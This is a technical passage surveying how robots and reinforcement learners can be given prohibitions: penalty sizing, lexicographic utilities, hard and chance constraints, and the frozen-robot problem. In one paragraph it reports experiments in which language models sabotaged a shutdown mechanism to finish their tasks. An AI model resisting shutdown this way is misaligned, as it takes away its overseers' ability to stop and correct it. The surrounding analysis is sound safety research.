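In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a sufficient penalty that a learning robot could estimate itself. In their setting, rewards are undiscounted and a run ends when the robot reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Actions can go wrong at random, so even the most careful robot may have an accident. They therefore call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

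The smallest example has four positions. From the start, one action leads straight to the unsafe position, and the other leads to the goal in two steps. Every step costs 1. If entering the unsafe position also costs 1, the robot scores best by going there, because that ends the run sooner. The penalty must exceed 2 before the goal becomes the better choice. The violation earns no reward and only saves the robot the cost of a longer trip, so a designer looking for tempting rewards could easily miss it.

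The Minmax penalty is the reward that the robot should receive in an unsafe state:

R_unsafe = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for one step. The diameter D measures the size of the problem as the longest average time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability C measures how much the robot's choices affect the result. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

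Nangue Tasse and colleagues give C as 1 for a task without randomness, and it approaches 0 as chance increasingly determines the outcome. In the four-position example, C is 1 − 2p when each action goes wrong with a probability p below one half. If p is 0.25, C is 0.5, which doubles the required penalty even if D stays the same. If p is 0.4, C is 0.2 and the penalty is five times as large. The penalty must grow because when being careful hardly reduces the chance of an accident, only a larger penalty makes the effort worthwhile.

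To prove this by the same reasoning, suppose the best-scoring policy were less safe than some other policy. In at least one state, switching to the safer policy would reduce the probability of an accident by C or more. With a penalty of (R_max − R_min) × D/C, this reduces the expected penalty by at least (R_max − R_min) × D. The policies' expected task rewards differ by at most that amount, because a run lasts at most D steps on average and each step earns between R_min and R_max. The safer policy would then have the higher score, which contradicts the assumption.

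According to the theorem, the threshold is also exact, so any smaller penalty produces unsafe behaviour. This claim is too strong. In a task whose rewards run from −1 to 1, suppose a robot has a single move, which takes it either to a safe end worth 1 or to an unsafe one. D and C are both 1, so the Minmax penalty is −2. But a reward of −1.5 in the unsafe state is enough, since the robot prefers 1 to −1.5. The Minmax penalty is better understood as large enough for any task rewards within the given range, though it may be much larger than a particular task requires. If the packing robot earned between 0 and 1 point per step and its longest run took 20 steps, the formula would give −20, while the knife on this table requires a penalty of just over 3.

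Calculating D and C exactly would require knowledge of every possible policy, so the learning algorithm approximates the penalty. It tracks the highest and lowest values that the robot has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty, which replaces the usual reward whenever the robot enters an unsafe state. The approximation sets C to 1, but repeated accidents lower the robot's value estimates, which gradually increases the penalty.

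Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a lava square | +1 at the goal, −0.1 per step, 25% of moves replaced by random ones; 70 training runs of 10,000 episodes | The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well |
| Robot driving among several hazards | Collision ends the episode, at most 1,000 steps per episode; 10 training runs | Far fewer collisions than three other methods, but lower returns |
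| Robot driving around one large hazard | Same rules, with varying amounts of random movement; 5 training runs | Random movement had little effect on collisions or returns |

In the lava grid, the researchers also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. With small penalties the robot often ended up in the lava, and with large ones it took longer to learn. When they increased the share of random moves from 0 to 50%, the algorithm learned a larger penalty, as the theory predicts. The robot still fell in more often, since it started right next to the lava.

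In the second environment, the other methods were TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and two methods designed to keep violations below a limit, which the researchers set to zero. All three learned to drive quickly towards the goal and collided often, while TRPO with the learned penalty took longer routes around the hazards. The other three methods lost only 1 point for a collision, so some of the improvement may come from the larger penalty, which would still support using penalties. Massiani, Heim and colleagues also point to an earlier benchmark on similar tasks in which penalty methods did better than one of the constrained algorithms.

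### Ranking several prohibitions

Nangue Tasse and colleagues treat every unsafe state as equally bad, although they acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. Different penalties can represent this difference in severity. In the earlier example, the robot could either brush a person's sleeve or strike a hand to pack one more item, and with a single penalty of 50 it chose to strike the hand. If the penalty is 100 for striking the hand and 50 for brushing the sleeve, the plans score −90 and −41 respectively, and the robot brushes the sleeve.

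To make a ranking hold, each penalty must exceed the combined value of everything ranked below it. Suppose the designer of the packing robot considers touching a person worse than holding the knife. The task is worth at most 10 points, so a one-time penalty of 11 for the knife is enough. The penalty for contact must then exceed 21, because the robot might have to give up all ten items and incur the knife penalty to avoid contact. If the knife penalty applies at every step and the robot may have to hold the knife for 20 steps, the penalty for contact must exceed 230.

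Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this with a penalty multiplier. Their simulated robots travel to a goal through a world with regions that they should avoid. Starting from a small cost for each ordinary step, the researchers multiply by the same number to get the penalty for each more serious kind of behaviour. With a step cost of 0.1 and a multiplier of 20, the penalties are:

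| Behaviour | Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | given | 0.1 |
| Passing through an undesirable region | 20 × 0.1 | 2 |
| Passing through a strictly forbidden region | 20 × 2 | 40 |
| Stopping in the wrong place | same as the row above | 40 |
| Stopping in the worst place | 20 × 40 | 800 |

The multiplier must be at least the number of steps in the longest detour the robot might need to avoid a bad region. In this example, the robot loses at most 2 points on a detour of up to 20 steps and 2 points for a single step through an undesirable region, so it takes the detour. Similarly, at the next level, the total penalty for 20 steps through undesirable regions is no more than the penalty for one step through a strictly forbidden region.

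The proof assumes that the result of every action is certain. Leahy and colleagues found that a smaller multiplier often works in practice. A designer who doesn't know the length of the longest detour has to estimate it, and the ranking can fail if the estimate is too low. In a larger building, for example, the robot would lose 6 points by taking a 60-step detour but only 2 by cutting through the undesirable region, so it would cut through.

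Penalties grow quickly with the number of levels. If an ordinary step has a penalty of 0.1 and each level multiplies it by 20, the penalty six levels up is 6.4 million. The designer also has to want the ranking these penalties produce. A robot built this way will pass through many undesirable regions to avoid a single step in a forbidden one, which may not always be the better outcome.

### The drawbacks of a huge penalty

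A very large penalty does little harm when a planner compares a list of complete plans whose outcomes are certain. The packing robot chooses plan A with P = 1,000,000 just as it does with P = 4. According to *Safe Value Functions*, the penalty also has no upper limit in theory. Very large penalties cause problems when a robot has to learn the values from experience, or when a computer has to approximate them.

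A learning robot starts with nearly random movements. If touching a person loses the robot a million points, a few early accidents outweigh anything it could gain by packing, and it may learn to keep its arm still before it has learned how to pack. Leahy and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem when their penalties made the early rewards very negative and the robots had more difficulty learning. They solved it by training the robots to reach their goals first and adding the penalties afterwards. This order works in a simulator, but a real robot that practises next to people would go through the first part of its training with no penalty for touching them.

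The other difficulty is numerical. Learning robots usually estimate values with a neural network, and one network has to represent both the penalty and the much smaller differences between permitted plans. If the penalty is a million, a 0.001% error in estimating it is 10 points, as much as the entire packing task is worth. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in one part produce large errors in the result. Even without estimation error, rounding can erase the differences between plans. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so with a penalty of that size, a plan that violates the rule and packs seven items gets the same stored score as one that violates it and packs ten.

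Whether a penalty is too large depends on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies robots that are penalised when a safeguard replaces their unsafe actions. On a pendulum task, every penalty size tested led to stable learning and fewer interventions by the safeguard. For a simulated quadrotor drone, only the larger penalties did. In a navigation task with an obstacle always between the start and the goal, a small penalty worked best. In that task, the most direct actions are usually unsafe, and the best safe path runs along the edge of what the safeguard permits.

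Massiani, Heim and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although larger ones are equally good in theory. Some algorithms search for it during training. Jiang and colleagues start with a large penalty and multiply it by 0.95 whenever none of the robot's most recent runs exceeded the cost limit. Otherwise, the penalty stays the same. The designer sets a minimum below which it cannot fall.

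This minimum matters because the recent runs may not include the situations where the robot would gain most by picking up the knife. If the knife never covered more than one item during training, a penalty of 1.5 would appear sufficient, but the robot would then pick up the knife the first time it covered three. Estimating the largest possible gain, as in the comparison of plans A and B, gives a minimum that does not depend on which situations came up.

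## Prohibitions without a price: infinite penalties, hard constraints and lexicographic order

The designer of the packing robot has to recheck a finite penalty whenever the task changes. A designer who wants the rule to hold regardless of what the robot could gain by breaking it can instead use an infinite penalty, a hard constraint or a lexicographic order. With the knife on the table, all three lead to plan A, whatever the items are worth. They differ when every plan carries some risk of a violation.

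### Three ways to remove the price

An infinite penalty keeps the step function and sets P to infinity. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) use it in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* to write strict safety requirements into a decision process. They add 0 to the cost of each step inside the permitted set and infinity to each step outside it. Plan A still scores 7, while plan B scores 10 − ∞, which is −∞. Discounting no longer weakens the penalty for a late violation, because infinity multiplied by 0.95²⁰⁰ is still infinity.

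A planner with a hard constraint removes the plans that violate it before comparing scores. In plan B the gripper holds the knife, so the planner removes that plan and chooses plan A, the best of those that remain.

A lexicographic order ranks plans the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The planner gives each plan two numbers, the negative of its probability of a violation and its task utility, which here is the number of items packed. Plan A gets (0, 7) and plan B gets (−1, 10). The planner chooses plan A because 0 is higher than −1, however many items plan B packs. Task utility would decide between plan A and another safe plan that packs six items.

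The three methods agree whenever outcomes are certain and at least one plan obeys the rule. They differ if the person may reach into the work area at any moment, because then even a motionless arm carries a small risk of contact.

| Choice | Infinite penalty | Hard constraint, no risk allowed | Lexicographic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A or plan B | Plan A | Plan A | Plan A |
| Slow packing (0.1% risk, 7 items) or fast packing (2% risk, 10 items) | Tie at −∞ | Deletes both | Slow packing |
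| Slow packing (0.1% risk, 7 items) or standing still (0.09% risk, no items) | Tie at −∞ | Deletes both | Standing still |

Any positive probability multiplied by −∞ is −∞, so an infinite penalty makes a risk of one in a million as bad as a risk of one in two. The lexicographic order ranks the smaller risk as better, but a planner that follows it gives up seven items to reduce the risk by one in ten thousand.

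Reinhardt and colleagues note that a problem with an infinite penalty has a solution only from states where some policy can stay inside the permitted set with probability 1. From any other state, the expected cost is infinite whatever the robot does. In their example, a controller must keep the level of an energy store between 0 and 1. It can add or remove up to 0.25 per step, and random disturbances never exceed 0.05, so it can always keep the level within those limits. If the disturbances followed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, every policy would have some chance of failing and therefore an infinite expected cost. Even in the bounded example, they used high but finite penalties.

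A hard constraint is absolute only if its limit on risk is zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates this with a path to a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The risk is the share of the path inside the region. A finite penalty or a constraint that permits a little risk can lead to a short cut through the region. With a limit of zero or a lexicographic order, the path goes all the way round.

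### Checking each action before it enters the plan

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a planner that works towards goals under hard constraints and uses no scores. A designer writes a prohibition as dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition that no action may make false. The paper's examples include never handling a gun and never deleting a file that has no backup. For the backup rule, C is the condition that every file still exists or is on tape.

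The definition covers only new violations. If C holds for an object at the start, it must still hold for that object after every action. A robot that starts with the knife in its gripper therefore doesn't have to put it down, whereas a penalty at every time step would give it a reason to let go. Dont-disturb constraints also can never contradict each other, because doing nothing satisfies all of them. For ordinary constraints, which require a condition to be true over some period, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of them is consistent.

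The planner starts from the goal and adds actions that achieve it or make other actions possible. Before adding an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint to work out when the effect would break it. Suppose the goal is to free disk space and the action is to delete the file paper.tex. The file would no longer exist, so the action breaks the backup rule if the file is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs. The table also applies them to the knife, under the rule that the gripper must not hold a weapon.

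| Repair | What it requires | Deleting paper.tex | Picking up the knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Impossible, since the file exists | Impossible, since the gripper is empty |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Impossible, since deletion always removes the file | Impossible, since the knife always ends up in the gripper |
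| Evade | The planner can satisfy the rule in another way | Copy the file to tape first | Possible only if the rule has an exception, such as for a knife in a sheath |
| Refuse | Nothing | Look for another way to free disk space | Look for another way to reach the items |

If the planner finds no other way, it rejects the goal. A robot with the goal of packing all ten items would then pack none, because without scores it cannot rank packing seven items above packing none. A planner that combines the same constraint with a task utility would choose plan A. Weld and Etzioni avoided utilities because finding the best plan may require examining every plan, while their planner can stop at the first acceptable one.

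They also defined a weaker constraint called restore, for tidiness such as closing drawers. The condition may be false during the plan but must be true again at the end, unless the goal conflicts with it. The planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal within the dont-disturb constraints. It then adds steps to clean up and abandons any clean-up goal it can't achieve. The planner therefore ranks prohibitions first, the goal second and tidiness third. If the designer of the packing robot used restore for the knife's position and had no other rule about the knife, the robot could pick it up as long as it put it back.

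Cleaning up can fail unnecessarily. If two actions achieve the goal and only one makes a permanent mess, the planner may choose that one in the first phase and never reconsider. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated, and they attribute this to most actions in kitchens and software being reversible.

Each check is quick because its running time grows only with the number of effects and the length of the constraint. How the constraints affect total search time is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to explore, but the planner may search much longer for a safe one, or never stop.

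The method assumes that the planner knows the initial state completely, that actions have exactly the predicted effects and that nobody else changes anything. These assumptions are reasonable for a knife lying on a table but fail for the person's hand, so a plan could pass every check and still end with the robot touching it. Weld and Etzioni left open how to relax these assumptions.

### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

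Suppose the packing robot must keep its arm still while a hand is in the work area and for two steps after the hand leaves. A snapshot of the work area does not show whether the hand left one step ago or ten. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) track compliance with such rules using a finite automaton, which is always in one of a few states and changes state according to what happens at each step. An automaton for the arm rule needs four states, one of which is "violation". The table gives the next state for each of the other three.

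| Current state | Hand present, arm still | No hand, arm still | No hand, arm moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Hand seen | Clear | Clear |
| Hand seen | Hand seen | One step waited | Violation |
| One step waited | Hand seen | Clear | Violation |

If the arm moves while a hand is present, the automaton always goes to "violation". Adding the automaton's state to the robot's description of the world restores the Markov assumption, since the current state again contains everything the planner needs.

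To enforce a rule, Quint and colleagues' controller checks its highest-ranked action against the automaton before carrying it out. If the action would lead to a violation, the controller moves down the ranking until it finds a permitted one. While someone's hand is in the work area, the packing robot would reject every movement and keep its arm still.

The researchers tested this veto on three Atari video games with eight combinations of game and rule. One rule forbade moving left, right, left and right in succession. With the veto on during the final test, no violations occurred in any of the eight combinations. When the veto operated only during training, violations occurred in seven, and in one they reached 14.6 per 100 steps.

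Finite penalties were less reliable in the same games. One rule for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, required the paddle to stay near the ball. Without enforcement, the trained player broke this rule 13.4 times per 100 steps. A finite penalty reduced this to 6.2, and the veto reduced it to zero. The largest penalty the researchers tried in these games was 0.01, so a larger one might have done better. The veto also lowered the average game score to 218, compared with 272 without enforcement and 315 with the penalty.

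The veto checks only the next action, so it works only if every situation leaves a permitted action, as was true in these games. If an arm is already swinging towards a hand too fast to stop, every available action leads to contact and the veto comes too late. It would have to block the earlier action that takes the robot out of the viability kernel, which requires a model of how the arm moves. The method also needs a ranked list of separate actions, which many controllers for continuous movement do not produce.

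### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory specifies when a single number per outcome can represent a set of preferences. The theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. As Shakerinava and colleagues present it, such a utility exists if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
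- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Continuity requires a probability α for which αp + (1 − α)r ≈ q, where ≈ means "equally good". Let p be packing ten items safely, q packing seven safely, and r striking the person's hand, with utilities of 10, 7 and −50. The two sides are equal when α is 0.95, so the robot would accept up to a 5% risk of striking the hand in order to pack three more items. If the utility of striking the hand is −1,000,000, the acceptable risk falls to about three in a million but stays above zero.

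Shakerinava and colleagues express an absolute prohibition as an axiom called Safety First, which says that a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe lottery. Suppose the choice is between packing seven items safely and a lottery that packs ten items safely with probability α and otherwise produces the unsafe outcome. The lottery is better than packing seven when α is 1 and worse for every α below 1. Because no value of α makes the two options equally good, continuity fails, and no real-valued utility can represent the prohibition.

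For a fixed list of plans, a large enough finite penalty produces the same choice as an absolute rule. The theorem rules out only a single utility that works for every lottery, including those with arbitrarily small risks. Shakerinava and colleagues also acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a utility, but one that may consist of several numbers in lexicographic order. His theorem doesn't specify how many. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two are enough if there is one infinitely bad outcome and continuity holds among the safe outcomes:

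u(outcome) = (0, task utility) if it is safe, and (−1, 0) if it is unsafe.

The expected value of the first number is the negative of the risk of becoming unsafe. For slow packing, with a 0.1% risk and seven items, the pair is (−0.001, 6.993). For fast packing, with a 2% risk and ten items, it is (−0.02, 9.8), so slow packing ranks higher.

Every unsafe outcome has the same utility, as with a single step, so a designer who wants to rank violations by severity needs to add another level to the order. Shakerinava and colleagues also caution that lexicographic objectives suit only aims that nobody would trade against each other, and such aims may be uncommon in practice.

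### Many tasks and one prohibition

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar conclusion from a different problem. They want an AI system to obey a shutdown instruction even when it could achieve more by continuing. They were responding partly to experiments in which several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

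No fixed bonus for obeying is large enough in every case, because the bonus must exceed the most that the system could gain by disobeying, and that gain grows with the number of tasks left. The same problem arises with the knife that blocks a conveyor belt.

Benavoli and colleagues then consider an infinite bonus and reject it, because every obedient plan would score infinity and the system could not choose between them. This objection applies less strongly to an infinite penalty, because the permitted plans keep their ordinary scores when the designer subtracts infinity from the plans that break the rule. The planner is only unable to compare two plans if both carry some risk of a violation.

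Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility that ranks obedience first and the tasks second. They call such utilities non-Archimedean. In an Archimedean system, enough small amounts add up to more than any large amount, so enough packed items would outweigh any penalty, whereas in a lexicographic order no number of packed items can outweigh disobedience. They also recommend building the top level into the system and learning only the task utility from people's choices, since recorded choices may not contain enough examples to teach the prohibition correctly.

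The approach works best for rules whose violation is easy to recognise and avoid. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to fetch coffee by car. Benavoli and colleagues consider a shutdown instruction easier to handle, because it is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences of obeying it. The rule against holding the knife is similarly clear, but the rule against touching a person is closer to "do not kill" because the robot may be unable to rule out contact.

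### Whether one reward can replace a constraint

Engineers often express safety requirements as a constrained Markov decision process. Besides the task reward, the robot receives one or more other rewards or costs, and the designer sets a limit on the expected total of each. The best policy earns the most task reward within those limits. Such a constraint is often far from an absolute prohibition. In some of Quint and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, for example, the limit allowed an expected cost of up to 25.

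Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argues that a designer cannot always replace the constraints with a single reward. This contradicts a strong reading of the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising the expected sum of one reward can express every goal.

His example has two positions, left and right. A robot on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point of task reward and −1 point of a second reward. A robot that starts on the right earns 1 point of each. Only the first step counts, and the average second reward must not fall below zero. Suppose the robot starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always moved right, the second reward would average −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which breaks the constraint. If it always stayed, the task reward would average only 0.2. The best policy is to move right in a quarter of the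 cases where the robot starts on the left, which gives an average task reward of 0.4 and an average second reward of zero.

The best policy therefore has to be random. It also depends on where the robot is likely to start, even though the robot knows its position when it acts. If it starts on the left only 60% of the time, it should move right two thirds of the time. An ordinary decision process with one reward always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point.

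Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the hope that adding the two rewards at the right exchange rate will produce the desired behavior. In his example the right rate is one to one, which makes moving right and staying equally good for a robot on the left. As in the two-action example from *Safe Value Functions*, a tie gives the robot no reason to choose one action at any particular frequency, such as the quarter of the time needed here.

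Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but a player who doesn't also choose at random can be exploited. The constrained problem similarly requires a policy that would still be best if someone readjusted the penalty.

Some learning algorithms readjust the penalty while improving the policy in small steps. They raise the penalty while the robot exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise. Szepesvári argues that the penalty must change faster than the policy. In his small simulation, the policy settled at the correct value when the penalty changed faster. When the policy changed faster, as in nearly all the papers he knew of, it kept swinging between the extremes. He had not seen a complete proof that changing the penalty faster works.

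A random policy's actions are also hard to explain or take responsibility for, because they depend on chance. However, when the robot may not randomise, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

These difficulties mainly affect rules that allow some violations. If the limit is zero and a safe policy exists, randomising gains nothing, because the robot must avoid every action that risks a violation. For a particular task with finitely many states and actions, a large enough finite penalty then leads to the same policy.

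Shakerinava and colleagues trace the need for randomness to the axioms, since constrained processes violate both independence and continuity, while lexicographic ones violate only continuity. They prove that a lexicographic process always has a non-random policy that is best from every starting state. But their proof assumes discounting at every level, and the probability of safety in their two-number utility is undiscounted. Discounting it to meet the assumption would make late violations matter less than early ones.

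### Learning to put safety first

A robot that learns from experience has only estimates of how safe its actions are. Suppose it estimates the risk of contact as 0.00100 for one action and 0.00101 for another. The difference may be noise, but a strict lexicographic comparison would still select the first action, even if the second were much better for the task. Learning algorithms therefore treat values that are close enough as equal.

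Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of doing this. A threshold is an absolute standard, such as arriving within 30 minutes. Slack is relative to the best possible result, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest route allows. In thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the robot estimates each action's value for each objective and ignores any improvement beyond the threshold. The method has no general guarantee of finding the best policy.

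One known failure occurs when the most important objective gives rewards or penalties along the way, such as a penalty for each step with the knife. The algorithm doesn't account for rewards or penalties the robot has already received. If the threshold allows a total loss of 2 points, a robot that has already lost 2 would treat losing 2 more as acceptable.

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze where the robot's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The first objective gives a reward only at the goal. If that reward and the threshold are both 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, an action that reaches the goal immediately has a value of 10, but one that reaches it a step later has a value of 9, which is below the threshold. The robot therefore concentrates on the goal and ignores the bad tiles until its last move. Without discounting, every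 action has a value of 10 because the robot can always reach the goal later, so it may never go there.

Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. The algorithm improves the most important objective until it meets its threshold, then improves the next one only in directions that should not harm the first. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When reaching the goal came first, only 4 of 10 did. The method can solve problems that the older one could not, but it is unreliable even in these small mazes.

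In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms with stronger guarantees. In one family, the robot keeps only the actions whose estimated safety is within a small tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest task value. Their proof that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy assumes finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a robot that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

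The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in the same state. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that designers generally can't know this difference in advance. Read literally, the condition also rules out exact ties in safety, which are the only cases where the task should decide. Presumably the condition applies only to actions whose values differ.

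A larger tolerance again allows the policy to trade a limited amount of safety for task performance. Skalse and colleagues prove that the final policy's safety value is below the best possible value by at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the shortfall is at most 0.1. If each contact with a person subtracts 1 point, that is a tenth of a contact per run, after discounting.

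The researchers compared their lexicographic algorithms, LDQN, LA2C and LPPO, with three constrained methods, RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC. LDQN compares the values of actions, while LA2C and LPPO adjust the policy directly. They trained each algorithm ten times in each environment.

| Environment | Safety cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Leaving a safe region | All except VaR_AC learned fairly safe behaviour; LDQN earned the most reward among the safe methods, LA2C and LPPO the least |
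| Crossing a grid to a goal, with 10% random moves | Entering unsafe squares | LDQN was the safest but earned no reward; LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned the most |
| Driving through a busy junction | Collisions | All methods collided about as often as a driver acting at random, but still learned to earn more reward |

LDQN's result on the grid is like that of the packing robot, which stands still to avoid a tiny extra risk. At the junction, the lexicographic algorithms got better at the task even though they had not learned to avoid collisions. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. For a rule against hitting people, it is a serious weakness, because a robot that can't learn to be safe should stop rather than get better at its job.

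None of these lexicographic algorithms guarantees safety during training. Their main advantage over constrained methods is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance how safe the robot can be. A constrained method needs a numerical limit. If the limit is too low, no policy can meet it, and if it is too high, the robot may take avoidable risks.

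## Prohibitions under uncertainty and when every plan violates them

So far the packing robot has known that the object lying on three of its items is a knife. In practice it has a camera image and a detection test that turns the image into a probability. Suppose the object is a knife with probability p and otherwise something harmless, such as a spatula. Plan A leaves the object alone and still scores 7. Plan B moves the object, packs all ten items and has an expected utility of

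10 − pP

The robot therefore moves the object whenever pP is below 3.

| Penalty P | The robot moves the object if p is |
|---|---|
| 4 | below 75% |
| 100 | below 3% |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.0003% |
| Infinite | exactly zero |

Every penalty above 3 led to the same plan while the robot was certain about the knife, but under uncertainty the penalty also determines how much risk the robot accepts. A penalty of 4, which was enough under certainty, lets it pick up an object that is more likely than not to be a knife. The accepted risk also rises with the gain, so if the object lay on five items, the limit at P = 100 would be 5%.

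Detectors that output probabilities almost never output exactly zero, so an infinite penalty also rules out moving a spatula. It even rules out plan A, because there is always a small chance that one of the free items is a weapon. At P = 1,000,000, the robot packs a 1-point item only if the chance that the item is a weapon is below one in a million.

This caution can leave many items unpacked. Suppose the robot meets 100 such piles a day and each object has a 0.1% chance of being a knife. With P = 1,000,000, it leaves all of them alone, and 300 items a day stay unpacked. If it moved the objects, it would lift a knife about once every ten days. The caution makes sense only if lifting a knife once is at least as bad as leaving 3,000 items unpacked.

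### Robots that stop moving

Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that she had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a stalled self-driving car. Its programmers had instructed it to avoid contact with moving objects, and it was avoiding something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Her account leaves unclear whether the car stopped because it mistook the bag for something solid or because its rule covered bags.

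Robots in crowds have a similar problem, called the frozen robot problem. In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) trace it to planners that guard against every possible movement of the people nearby. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within a 3-metre radius after two seconds. With a dozen people in a room, these circles cover the whole floor, so every path crosses a place where somebody might be.

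### Chance constraints

The usual remedy is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a violation to stay at or below a limit:

P(violation) ≤ δ

The planner removes every plan whose risk is above the limit and picks the remaining plan with the highest task utility. With a limit of 1%, the packing robot rejects fast packing, which has a 2% risk of touching the person. It then chooses slow packing, which packs seven items at a 0.1% risk, over standing still, which packs none at a 0.09% risk. A lexicographic order would have made it stand still, because that plan has the lowest risk.

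Trevisan and colleagues built a chance constraint into a controller that compares 400 randomly varied paths, each 20 time steps long. It therefore needs 8,000 collision probabilities in every planning cycle. To get them quickly, the controller draws one set of random points for each time step, estimates how likely a pedestrian is to be at each point, and reuses those estimates for all 400 paths. The risk part of the cost at each step is

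w_soft × p + w_hard × (1 if p is above the limit, 0 otherwise)

where p is the estimated probability of hitting anyone. The second term is a step function again, but the step is now in the probability of a collision. The first term favours lower risk on both sides of the limit.

The soft term also gives the robot a reason to check uncertain objects. Suppose the object on the pile has a 1% chance of being a knife, the limit is 2%, and the robot could find out by moving its camera. If it lifts the object without looking, it stays within the limit and packs ten items. If it looks first, it packs ten items 99% of the time and seven when it finds a knife, which averages 9.97. A planner with only a chance constraint would therefore lift without looking. With a finite penalty of 100, lifting without looking scores 9 and looking first still scores 9.97, so the robot looks. Any penalty above 3 has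 the same effect in this example.

The controller cannot guarantee that it will stay within the limit. Its estimates wrongly put a path below the threshold in fewer than 2% of cases, compared with an exact calculation. The final command is also an average of many paths, so it can exceed the limit even when every path stays within it.

A chance constraint also depends on accurate probabilities. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) describes what goes wrong when they are inaccurate. If the robot is underconfident about where people will be, it freezes. If it is overconfident, its plans meet the limit according to its own predictions, but it hits people more often than the limit permits.

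Extreme underconfidence can have the opposite effect, which Serfling and colleagues call probability dilution. Suppose the robot's path sweeps half a square metre of floor. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere in a one-square-metre area that includes the path, the risk is 50% and the robot stops. If poor tracking expands that area to 100 square metres, the risk falls to 0.5%, which is under a 2% limit, so the worse sensor makes the same path acceptable.

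Serfling and colleagues recommend testing planners with measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a collision and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise). Developers usually report only collisions and completed trips, but a robot that rarely hits anyone may still estimate risk poorly. Several studies have found that robots collide far less often than their limit allows, a sign of needless caution.

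### Adding up small risks

Suppose the packing robot must lift five items from beside the person's hand, and each lift carries an independent 1% risk of contact. Every lift passes a 2% limit. The chance of at least one contact is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

which is more than twice the limit. Both crowd controllers apply their limit to each time step separately, so they have this weakness.

To limit the risk of a whole plan, engineers often use Boole's inequality, which holds that the probability of at least one event is no greater than the sum of the events' separate probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to replace one overall limit with individual limits that add up to no more than the overall one. Splitting a 2% limit equally over five lifts gives each lift 0.4%, which is too low for the robot to make any of them.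 If two lifts got 1% each and the others got nothing, the robot could pack the two most valuable items. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this to allocating a scarce resource, with the planner choosing the split that least reduces task performance.

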